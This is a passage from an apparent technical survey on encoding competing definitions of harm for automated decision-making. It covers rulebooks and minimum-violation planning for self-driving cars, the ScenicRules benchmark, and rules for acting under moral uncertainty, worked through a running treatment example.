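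When the threshold is measured from the best value, losing an option that the doctor was not going to take can, oddly, change her choice. With the ranking in the top row of the table and a slack of 0.5, surgery drops out because it falls 0.6 short of waiting on the counterfactual definition, and the doctor gives the drug. If waiting then becomes impossible, the best remaining counterfactual value is the drug's 0.5. Surgery's 0.4 is now close enough, and the doctor chooses surgery because it scores better on the temporal definition. A fixed minimum of 0.5 would avoid this, since surgery would fail it either way.

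### Breaking the least important rules

Planners for robots and cars predict one outcome for each plan, so they usually rank single runs instead of probabilities. Minimum-violation planning looks for a plan that follows every rule. If there is none, it looks for a plan that breaks only the least important rules.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) sorts a car's rules into ranked classes. Suppose comfort is at the bottom, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle, and avoiding collisions is at the top. The program first tries to keep all the rules. If it can't, it drops the comfort rules. If that fails, it restores them and drops the middle class, then drops both, and only then tries dropping the rules against collisions. With N classes, the program may make up to 2^N attempts. Each attempt is a series of small optimisation problems,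 which usually take less than 0.01 seconds each.

The same program can grade a past drive, failing it if a better one was possible. Xiao and colleagues warn that this could fail too many drives, since even a slightly better alternative is enough. The standard is also purely relative, so a car that kills someone passes if every alternative was at least as bad.

A planner of this kind would find no conflict in the treatment example if it knew the patient's type and whether surgery would succeed. Waiting does a type B patient no harm under any definition, and neither does successful surgery on a type A patient. If surgery on a type A patient would fail, the drug is the best choice because it violates only the temporal definition, which the other two actions also violate. All six rankings therefore recommend the same action in each case. The definitions conflict only because the doctor has to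 choose before she knows these facts, so someone must specify how the ranking applies to chances as well as to single runs.

### Rulebooks

A full ranking requires a decision about every pair of rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) introduced rulebooks, in which a priority relation ranks some pairs of rules and may leave others unranked. Each rule gives a run a number, which is 0 if the run complies and grows with the size of the violation, much like a robustness score with the sign reversed. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does.

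If the rulebook ranks no rule above any other, x counts as at least as good as y only if it does at least as well on every rule, which is the comparison used to define a Pareto curve. If the rules are ranked in a single chain, the result is lexicographic order. A rulebook can also rank some rules above others and leave other pairs unranked.

Censi and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle. One path is blocked, one passes close to the obstacle within the lane, and two cross the lane boundary to leave more room, one of them longer than the other. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and keeping the path short last, but doesn't rank lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle against each other. All three open paths then beat the blocked one, and the shorter wide path beats the longer one. The rulebook doesn't rank the close path against either wide path.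 This doesn't make them equally good, because if they were, shortening one slightly would make it better than the other, and it doesn't. Ranking clearance above lane keeping favours the shorter wide path, and the opposite ranking favours the close path.

The paper presents such gaps as an advantage because they let manufacturers decide details that don't matter to the specification. Rival definitions of harm would create gaps on questions people care about a great deal, and the manufacturer would still decide those questions.

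Censi and colleagues also prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference already set by the rulebook: ranking a pair of rules that was unranked, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse existing preferences. A regulator adding a fourth definition of harm could therefore be sure of preserving them only by ranking it last, which supporters of that definition would be unlikely to accept.

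Testers have less need to resolve the gaps. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches simulated traffic for situations in which a self-driving car fails. If two failures are incomparable and the search has found nothing worse than either, the program keeps both. In one test, the car had to stay at least five metres away from each of five vehicles. With a full or partial ranking of these requirements, the search broke four of them when it ran one simulation at a time and all five when it ran several in parallel. Without a ranking, it broke three when it ran one at a time and four in parallel. The researchers also tested the "all" rule for combining definitions, which counts a run as a failure only if it breaks all five requirements. That search, which used a different sampling method, found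 no failures.

### Turning a rulebook into one number

A single number is convenient for comparing whole systems. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses the error value, which comes from *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (Chang, Xu and colleagues), a paper on priorities that change over time. Each rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. If a rulebook has "no collision" at the top, another rule below it and two clearance rules tied at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that breaks "no collision" and one clearance rule has an error value of 9. Breaking a rule always adds more to the error value than breaking all the rules below it combined, so the error value is consistent with the ranking.

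The score, however, ignores the size of a violation, so a scrape counts the same as a fatal crash. The score of 9 also doesn't show which clearance rule the car broke. The scoring even ranks pairs that the rulebook deliberately left unranked. Suppose a rulebook places the temporal definition of harm above the non-comparative one and leaves the counterfactual one unranked. The temporal definition then has a weight of 2 and the others have 1, so a temporal harm counts twice as much as a counterfactual harm. A supporter of the counterfactual definition could reverse this by adding two trivial rules beneath it, which would raise its weight to 4.

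Averaging error values over many runs also loses the strict ranking. With three fully ranked definitions, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. An action that violates only the top definition, in 10% of runs, has an average error value of 0.4, and an action that always violates only the second has an average of 2. The first action is better on average, but the second is better under a strict ranking of the probabilities because it never violates the top definition. The average may well be the more sensible guide, but its two-to-one weighting comes from a formula rather than from anyone's view about harm. In a full ranking of 19 rules, the top rule would weigh 262,144 times as much as the bottom one.

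### How well do ranked rules match human judgement?

ScenicRules contains 19 driving rules taken from earlier research. The rules can be prioritized in more than 10^35 ways, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, then rules about staying on the correct part of the road, with progress and passenger comfort last. Users can change the order to suit the situation, for example by ranking progress above driving on the correct side for an ambulance on duty.

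The benchmark tests driving software in 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports. Chang and colleagues tested two drivers on it, one following fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. Between 77% and 99% of the simulated runs broke at least one rule, depending on the driver and the type of scenario. The error value was more informative than this count. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, both drivers broke at least one rule in over 96% of runs, but the average error value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.470 for the rule-based driver and 0.252 for the trained one.

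Chang and colleagues used the dataset from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) to test whether the ranking matches what people think. The dataset has 92 traffic scenarios, with several ways of driving through each. Sixty-five experienced North American drivers watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable driving, giving 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. A statistical model turned these judgements into one preferred option per pair, and the table shows how often various methods picked that option. Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of their rulebook for this test because of the dataset's limitations.

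| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| 14-rule rulebook of Helou and colleagues, with a decision tree for pairs it can't compare | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| ScenicRules | 80.9% |
| ScenicRules with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Median individual annotator | 84.1% |
| ScenicRules with a separate ranking for each scenario | 86.0% |

ScenicRules thus agrees with the crowd almost as closely as a typical member does, without any training on the data. Chang and colleagues mention no held-out judgements for the test of separate rankings, so part of the gain may come from fitting each ranking to the answers used to score it. The result is more informative as an upper limit on agreement. With safety-critical rules fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and even the best order for each scenario disagrees with the crowd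 on 14% of pairs.

Some of these disagreements have an identifiable cause. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default ranking favours changing lanes to keep a distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. In another pair of runs, the first crosses slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the second passes much too close to a vehicle on the right. The rulebook of Helou and colleagues ranks being on the wrong side of the road as more serious, yet all 14 annotators preferred the first run. The researchers suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data, which would allow slack in the size of a violation instead of its probability.

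Rankings do worst where people disagree. On 763 pairs, more than 90% of annotators chose the same option, and the rulebook with a decision tree matched the majority about 87% of the time. On 180 pairs, the annotators split 60 to 40 or closer, and the match fell to 57%, not much better than chance. For another driving dataset, *DriveJudge* (2026) removes pairs without a clear human preference because forced choices add noise. That makes sense for a driving benchmark, but a dataset about harm would lose the cases on which the competing definitions disagree.

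### The same rule in different words

People have to write a rule precisely before they can rank it, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to write it. Chang and colleagues reworded some of their rules and compared the results with those of the original version, which agreed with the crowd on 80.97% of all pairs.

| Rewording | Agreement | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed |
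|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all the moments when the car is too close to another vehicle, instead of taking the worst one | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Classify vehicles as in front, left or right by the direction the car is facing, instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The second rewording changed the preferred run in only 23 pairs, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 pairs, about 15% of the total. So in at least 228 pairs, the preferred run stayed the same but the reason for preferring it changed. Agreement with the crowd moved by less than one percentage point, so this change would be hard to detect from data on which option people prefer. It would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know why the car acted as it did or who was at fault.

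Changing what counts as the correct side of the road altered three times as many preferences. One likely reason is that this rule belongs to a higher group than the clearance rules, and a strict ranking magnifies changes near the top. The treatment example shows the same effect. If the non-comparative definition comes first and its minimum rises from 3 to 4.5, the drug loses its perfect score and the doctor operates instead. The same change has no effect if the counterfactual definition comes first. People who agree on a ranking can therefore still disagree about what to do, and the wording of the top definition is most worth debating.

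### Do rival definitions of harm have an order?

Rankings suit driving because people largely agree on the order. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset for explaining driving decisions, ranks avoiding collisions first, then obeying regulations, then road geometry and comfort, and then efficiency, much as ScenicRules does. A strict order can also protect a priority that a learned model might miss. In one pair from the Reasonable Crowd, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook also ranked hitting the vehicle as the better option. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although their overall agreement with the crowd was slightly higher than the rulebook's.

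The agreement weakens once the rules concern responsibility for harm. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. When the rules treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with a vehicle coming the wrong way. Two people who both put safety first could easily disagree about which choice is right.

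Supporters of rival accounts of harm dispute the order itself. Someone who holds the non-comparative account thinks the temporal account is wrong about what harm is, not that it describes a less important kind of harm, so even second place is more than she thinks it deserves. Yet second place gives the temporal account's supporters almost nothing, because it has no effect in the treatment example unless the slack is large.

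Giving priority only to harms that every definition recognises doesn't settle the disagreement, because people can agree that an outcome is harmful without agreeing that avoiding it comes before everything else. For example, a hospital could give top priority to avoiding outcomes that all three definitions classify as harm, such as a failed operation, and leave the definitions unranked below that. This would exclude surgery, which has a 0.2 chance of failing, and leave waiting and the drug incomparable. But a supporter of the temporal definition would object that surgery harms 20% of patients, while each alternative harms 50%.

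Still, someone has to choose among the definitions, and a ranking at least puts that choice in writing. A rulebook's verdict can be traced to the rule that decided it, which is much harder with a random forest. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems* explains that the ranking in ScenicRules is a file that users can edit or replace. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers. The wording test suggests that such a debate must cover each rule's wording as well as its rank.

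With three definitions, the debate could be quite concrete. The six rankings lead to only three policies: always waiting, always operating and always giving the drug. People can compare how each policy affects patients' well-being without first agreeing on what harm is.

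## What happens when each definition is weighted by how likely it is to be right?

When definitions of harm are ranked, the top one usually decides the result. Someone who thinks the counterfactual definition is probably right, but is far from sure, may want each definition to count in proportion to her credence in it, which is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is right. Philosophers call her situation moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is right or good that can remain even when someone knows all the relevant facts.

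*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. The thousandth digit of π is fixed, but someone who doesn't know it and has a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. A doctor who is unsure which definition of harm is right could likewise use their credence in each one to decide what to do.

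The analogy works only if one of the definitions is right. If Bradley is correct that the concept of harm is a jumble, none of them is right, and the doctor's credences can't be estimates of which one is. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, instead treat credence as the extent to which a society endorses a theory, so a hospital could weight each definition by the share of its patients who accept it. The calculations stay the same, but the weights may be very different.

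### Rules for acting under moral uncertainty

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main rules using a choice of dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and the pie would do most for her welfare. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, which makes the pie right. She has a credence of 0.3 that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favours the linguine, and 0.1 that the welfare of all animals matters, which favours the curry. Her remaining 0.2 is in a theory that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes.

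Under My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the theory in which she has the highest credence, so she orders the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, so she orders the linguine, which has a 0.5 chance of being permissible, compared with 0.4 for the pie and 0.3 for the curry.

Neither rule considers how much is at stake. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does. The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory, CWᵢ(a), is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The rule is to choose the option a with the highest value of

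Σ cᵢ · CWᵢ(a),

where cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Newberry and Ord think this rule would probably favour the curry. If only human welfare matters, Kira loses a little pleasure by ordering it, whereas the other theories treat some of the alternatives as seriously wrong.

Newberry and Ord's own proposal is a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so Kira's parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small party could affect the result of such a lottery, which gives the others a reason to compromise with it. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the parliament never adopts an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord expect this parliament to choose the curry as well.

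Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each theory has a representative who controls a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to its credence. If the resources can't be divided, the representative gets that chance of making the decision. The representatives then look for a deal that all of them prefer. With two theories, the deal is the option a that maximises

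(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d)),

where d is what happens without a deal. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

In one of their examples, giraffes are in one shaft of a flooding mine and canaries are in the other. One theory values the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the first shaft is worth 10 under either theory. Blocking the second is worth 20 under the equal theory and 5 under the other, and leaving both open is worth 16 under the equal theory and 8 under the other. If the theories have equal credence and their representatives make no deal, a coin toss decides which shaft to block, which is worth an average of 15 under the equal theory and 7.5 under the other. Both representatives therefore agree to leave both shafts open, although neither theory ranks that option first.

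### Planning with a belief over specifications

Engineers face a similar problem when a robot has to work out its instructions from examples. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching a person. If the person always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, this could be a convention or a coincidence, so the robot assigns a credence to each of several specifications in temporal logic. They propose four ways to score a run using these credences. In the table, [φ] is 1 if the run satisfies specification φ and −1 if it doesn't.

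| Criterion | Score of a run | Closest rule for moral uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | [φ*], where φ* has the highest credence | My Favourite Theory |
| Maximum coverage | Σ [φᵢ] | Expected choiceworthiness with equal credences |
| Minimum regret | Σ cᵢ[φᵢ] | Expected choiceworthiness with all violations equally bad |
| Chance constrained | Σ cᵢ[φᵢ], using only the most likely specifications, just enough for their credences to reach 1 − δ | None |

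They recommend maximum coverage when the specifications come from different experts, and minimum regret when they come from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few specifications are likely and many are improbable.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target and avoid a hazard. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to this being the whole task, and 0.3 to also having to visit a waypoint first. Under minimum regret, going straight to the target scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and visiting the waypoint first scores 1. If the detour has a probability p of running into the hazard, which scores −1, its average score is 1 − 2p, so the detour is worth taking when p is below 0.3.

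To find the best policy, Shah and colleagues combine the model with automata for the specifications, as in multi-objective model checking. The result is an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which standard algorithms can solve. The example needs only 5 of the 12 possible automaton states. Under minimum regret, the best policy σ maximizes Σ cᵢP(σ, φᵢ), the same kind of weighted sum that can trace a Pareto curve.

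The most likely criterion closely matches My Favourite Theory, except in how it treats ties. MacAskill and colleagues describe a refined version of My Favourite Theory that uses the second-favourite theory when the favourite permits every option, whereas the most likely criterion leaves such ties open.

If outcomes are certain and each theory permits exactly the runs that satisfy its specification, the minimum regret score depends only on the total credence of the theories that permit an option. Minimum regret then agrees with both My Favourite Option and a simple form of expected choiceworthiness. When outcomes are uncertain, it can disagree with My Favourite Option. None of the four criteria corresponds to the parliament or the market, because none allows bargaining between theories, where one point is conceded in return for another.

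### Credences in the treatment example

The table gives the minimum-regret sum for the doctor's three actions, with credences in the order counterfactual, temporal, non-comparative.

| Credences | Wait | Drug | Surgery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Wait |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | Surgery |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 | Drug |
| 1/3 each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Three-way tie |

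In the first three rows, the doctor would make the same choice by following her favourite definition. The rules give different answers when the credences are closer together. With credences of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the temporal definition is her favourite and recommends surgery, but waiting has the higher sum, 0.675 against 0.66. Surgery is also the option most likely to be best, so My Favourite Option gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory here, and minimum regret gives a different one.

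Maximum coverage can't help the doctor at all. It ignores her credences, so the result is always the tie in the last row.

The chance-constrained criterion's choice can depend heavily on which definition it drops. With credences of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, minimum regret narrowly favours the drug over surgery, by 0.685 to 0.68. If δ is 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion drops the counterfactual definition, under which surgery is the worst of the three actions, and favours surgery by 0.56 to 0.535.

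The market doesn't help in this example because the three probabilities of avoiding harm add up to 2 for every policy, so no deal benefits all the representatives. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what to do in such a case. The doctor could draw lots in proportion to her credences, or take the action most likely to win the draw, which is the one recommended by the definition she thinks most likely to be right. If a fourth treatment avoided harm with probability 0.78 under every definition, all the representatives would prefer it to the lottery, which with equal credences gives them only 0.63, 0.60 and 0.77.

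If the parliament voted on two actions at a time, the results would form a cycle. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, waiting beats the drug by 40 votes to 30, since the temporal delegates are indifferent. The drug beats surgery by 70 to 30, but surgery beats waiting by 60 to 40. Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect of their approach.

### Equally likely harms need not be equally bad

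Adding up the probabilities of harm under different definitions, weighted only by how likely each definition is to be right, assumes that the harms would be equally bad. If temporal harm and counterfactual harm each have a probability of 0.2, they are equally likely, but that doesn't mean they would be equally bad.

Suppose the doctor's credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but a temporal harm would be twice as bad as either of the others. The expected badness is 0.45 for waiting, 0.50 for the drug and 0.42 for surgery, so she should operate instead of waiting. Raising her credence in the temporal definition would have had the same effect. Her choice depends only on the product of credence and severity, so nobody can tell from it which of the two she changed.

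A natural alternative is to measure each harm in points of well-being. The next table shows how many points, on average, patients fall below each definition's level.

| Action | Below untreated outcome | Below 5 | Below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surgery | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

With these figures, the drug is the best choice for all four sets of credences in the earlier table, including the set with equal credences. Surgery is worse than the drug under every definition, so no credences could justify choosing it. Surgery's failures are rare but severe, and the probability of harm alone doesn't measure that severity.

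Even with points, someone still has to decide whether a point below the untreated outcome is as bad as a point below the minimum of 3. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. According to one argument, it has no solution because the size of each theory's unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of a theory's choiceworthiness numbers by ten doesn't change how its options compare with one another, and no theory determines how its unit compares with another theory's.

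A seemingly natural way of comparing theories can have absurd results. MacAskill and colleagues report an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden involving a theory that values total well-being and another that values average well-being. In the example, one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then means choosing the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

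MacAskill and colleagues answer that comparisons are often possible, and are easiest when two views differ on a single issue. For example, killing an animal is a much more serious wrong if animals have the same rights as humans than if they don't. Definitions of harm are closer to this case than to Hedden's, because their supporters can share a scale of well-being and agree about the rest of ethics while disagreeing about where losses start to count as harm. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that a point of harm matters equally under each definition. But someone may hold the non-comparative view because she thinks being badly off is far worse than losing something. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this, since they think a person's reasons for accepting a theory can affect how its scale should compare with others.

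They also suggest that all theories could measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this replaces one difficulty with another. On that scale, one version of utilitarianism could assign twice as much value to everything as another. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so any division of credence between them is arbitrary.

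When scores can't be compared across theories, they can be rescaled to give each theory equal influence. One method sets each theory's best available option to 1 and its worst to 0. Another, which MacAskill and colleagues prefer, gives every theory's scores the same variance. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, both methods rank surgery first in the treatment example, whereas the unscaled sum ranked waiting first. The temporal probabilities range only from 0.5 to 0.8, so rescaling stretches them the most.

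Rescaling from best to worst also means that an option nobody would choose can change how the others rank. Suppose the fourth option is a poison that harms every patient under every definition. Including it lowers the worst score on each definition to 0, so the temporal scores are stretched much less. Waiting then scores higher than surgery again, at about 0.74 to 0.70. A developer could therefore change a system's choices by adding an action that the system will never take.

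### Can an unlikely theory take over?

Allowing severities to differ raises the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence decides the choice because the stakes are enormous under that theory. Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door of the left room. Under utilitarianism, going left has a value of −1 and going right has a value of −2. Under a duty-based theory, the values are −10,000 and −1,000, because going left means abandoning someone in immediate danger. If the robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in the duty-based theory, the expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for going left and −11.98 for going right. The robot therefore goes right, although it has a credence of 0.99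 that it should go left.

To define fanaticism precisely, Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if it fixes the ranking of the actions by itself, even though the remaining theories would rank them differently. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any set of theories and actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that are dominant. They prove the following results for k between 0 and 0.5:

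- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small.
- Maximin, which chooses the action whose lowest evaluation by any theory is highest, is also k-fanatical for every k.
- The trimmed mean, which removes theories with the highest and lowest evaluations of an action, up to a credence of t at each end, is k-fanatical only if k is greater than t.
- The highest median, which compares actions by their credence-weighted median evaluation, is not k-fanatical for any k.

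If the robot trims a credence of 0.1 from each end, it drops the duty-based theory and goes left. It also goes left if it picks the option with the highest median, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this rule lets a theory with a credence above 0.5 determine the choice alone, whatever the stakes under the others. They suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise.

In the treatment example, the highest median favours surgery for all four sets of credences in the earlier table. Surgery's median probability is 0.8 in each case because it reaches 0.8 on two of the three definitions, and its 0.4 on the counterfactual definition doesn't affect the median. This is surprising because surgery was never the best action when the doctor counted points of well-being.

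Minimum regret can't become fanatical in this way, since each definition's figure is a probability. A definition with a credence of 0.01 can change the difference between two policies by at most 0.01, so it can change the choice only when they are nearly tied. Inflated stakes don't affect the market either, because multiplying a theory's numbers by ten multiplies every product in the Nash formula by ten and leaves the best deal unchanged. But when a low-credence definition describes a harm that really would be catastrophic, minimum regret gives no extra weight to the catastrophe.

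### Worse under every definition

Rules that avoid comparisons between theories have a different weakness when there are several decisions. The following example restates Gustafsson's argument in terms of harm, with his values divided by ten to make them probabilities. A hospital has a credence of 0.5 in each of two definitions of harm. It expects a report that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but it doesn't know which one. It will then choose between a bold treatment and a cautious one. The cautious treatment avoids harm with probability 0.4 under both definitions. The bold one avoids harm with probability 0.5 under the definition the report supports and 0.1 under the other.

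If the hospital follows its favourite definition, it will choose the bold treatment whatever the report concludes. If the first definition is right, the report has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the hospital's policy avoids harm with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The probability is also 0.34 if the second definition is right. Always choosing the cautious treatment would avoid harm with probability 0.4, so the hospital's policy is worse under both definitions. This calculation doesn't require comparing the severity of the two kinds of harm.

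The report changes what the bold treatment does, which may seem strange, but Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which the stakes don't depend on the evidence. The argument also applies to My Favourite Option and both methods of rescaling, because with two options they all follow the more likely theory. Minimum regret passes the test. The bold treatment's sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is below 0.4, so the hospital chooses the cautious treatment.

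A possible defence is to choose the whole policy before the report arrives. The best policy under the first definition is then to use the bold treatment only if the report favours that definition. The best policy under the second is the reverse. Using the bold treatment in both cases isn't best under either definition. More generally, a policy that is best under one definition can't be worse than another policy under every definition.

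Gustafsson objects to this defence that sticking to the plan means ignoring new moral evidence, and that it gives one moment a special status for no good reason. These objections are weaker against a program that synthesises a policy before each run and keeps its credences fixed, since it receives no moral evidence during the run. But a hospital that synthesises a new policy whenever its credences change is again deciding step by step, so planning in advance protects it only while its credences stay the same.

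Protection also depends on how many decisions are settled together. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that votes on each decision separately can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. A single vote on all the decisions would prevent this, but would be far too complex to hold. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One of her theories attaches much more importance to the donation, and the other to the killing. If the theories bargain over both choices together, each determines the choice that matters more under that theory, so Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, a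 coin toss settles each one.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a plan should cover whatever the agent is capable of deciding now. A person can decide only a limited amount in advance, but a synthesised policy already specifies what to do in every state of a model. In practice, the engineer sets the limit by choosing whether the model covers one patient or a year of patients. Gustafsson concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness may still be the best rule, even if the comparisons it needs are arbitrary, as long as the exchange rates between theories never change. A hospital could do this by publishing a severity for each kind of harm and keeping those numbers fixed when its credences change.

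### Planning with several moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) brought moral uncertainty into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. According to Kolker and colleagues, each moral theory in this method learns to vote on what the system does at each step, with a limited voting budget. A theory's relative influence depends on its credence, meaning how likely it is thought to be right, and its preferences are represented as utilities. Szabo and colleagues later formally defined fanaticism for work of this kind, and Kolker and colleagues replaced the votes with arguments and the credences with ranks.

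The model, a multi-moral MDP, adds a set of moral theories to an ordinary MDP and ranks them, allowing ties. The theories don't need a common scale. One can use numbers for well-being while another records only whether anyone has broken a prohibition. The planner first computes the Pareto curve without randomising, so it can't choose a policy that is worse than another by every theory.

To choose among the rest, the planner uses what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, judging a decision from the standpoint of each way it could turn out. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret giving up the chance to save lives.

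Each possible run of a policy provides an argument that the policy was right. Under a given theory, a run of another policy defeats this argument if the first run violated the theory, the other run didn't, and the first policy was more likely to violate it. A defeat doesn't count if the first policy is preferable under a higher-ranked theory. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that its argument is defeated, summed over the theories. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

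In the treatment example with equally ranked definitions, waiting and the drug each have a non-acceptability of 1, and surgery has 0.8. Surgery does better here than in the three-way tie because when an operation fails, nobody can complain about temporal harm, since both alternatives had a higher risk of it. Kolker and colleagues also give a formula that counts every defeating run separately. Its scores are 3 for waiting, 2 for the drug and 2.2 for surgery, so the doctor should give the drug instead.

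The main test extends the story of Hal, who could steal Carla's insulin. His own supply arrives in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal has a 0.2 chance of getting caught on the way to her house, and he can leave money behind.

| Theories and their ranks | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Policy | Non-acceptability |
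|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare, then Hal's | −10.21 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, then Carla's | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on stealing, all equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, equal, then Carla's welfare | −8.93 | −1.10 | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

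Stealing has the same expected utilities in the first and third rows, but its non-acceptability falls from 0.109 to 0 when Hal's welfare ranks first. Carla is no safer, since the ranking only blocks the objections on her behalf, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the dilemma is resolved. Kolker and colleagues attribute part of the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 to compensation, but Carla's welfare also ranks lower in the last row, which could explain some of it.

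They also ran versions in which getting the insulin was an ordinary goal to be reached within a limited number of steps, and the only moral considerations were Carla's welfare and, in one version, the ban on stealing. The planner then chose a policy that was better for Carla (−0.77) and much worse for Hal (−18.39).

All of these runs took less than a tenth of a second, on a model with 286 combinations of state and time. But a policy can have exponentially many runs, and the planner has to compare the arguments from all of them. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

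## How does a monitor score a single run against several specifications?

When a monitor checks a single run, its verdict of "true", "false" or "?" doesn't show how narrowly the system met or missed a requirement. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) gives the example of a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. With a minute left, being 10 feet short is less alarming than being 100 feet short. A robustness score captures this difference, because its sign shows whether the run satisfies the specification and its size shows by what margin. A monitor with several specifications produces several margins, which are harder to combine than verdicts.

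### How to calculate robustness

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a common language for such specifications. It describes signals, which are quantities that vary over time, such as speed or well-being. Its temporal operators can have time limits, so F[0,2] means "at some point within the next two time units". The most commonly used scoring rules, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), rely on minimums and maximums:

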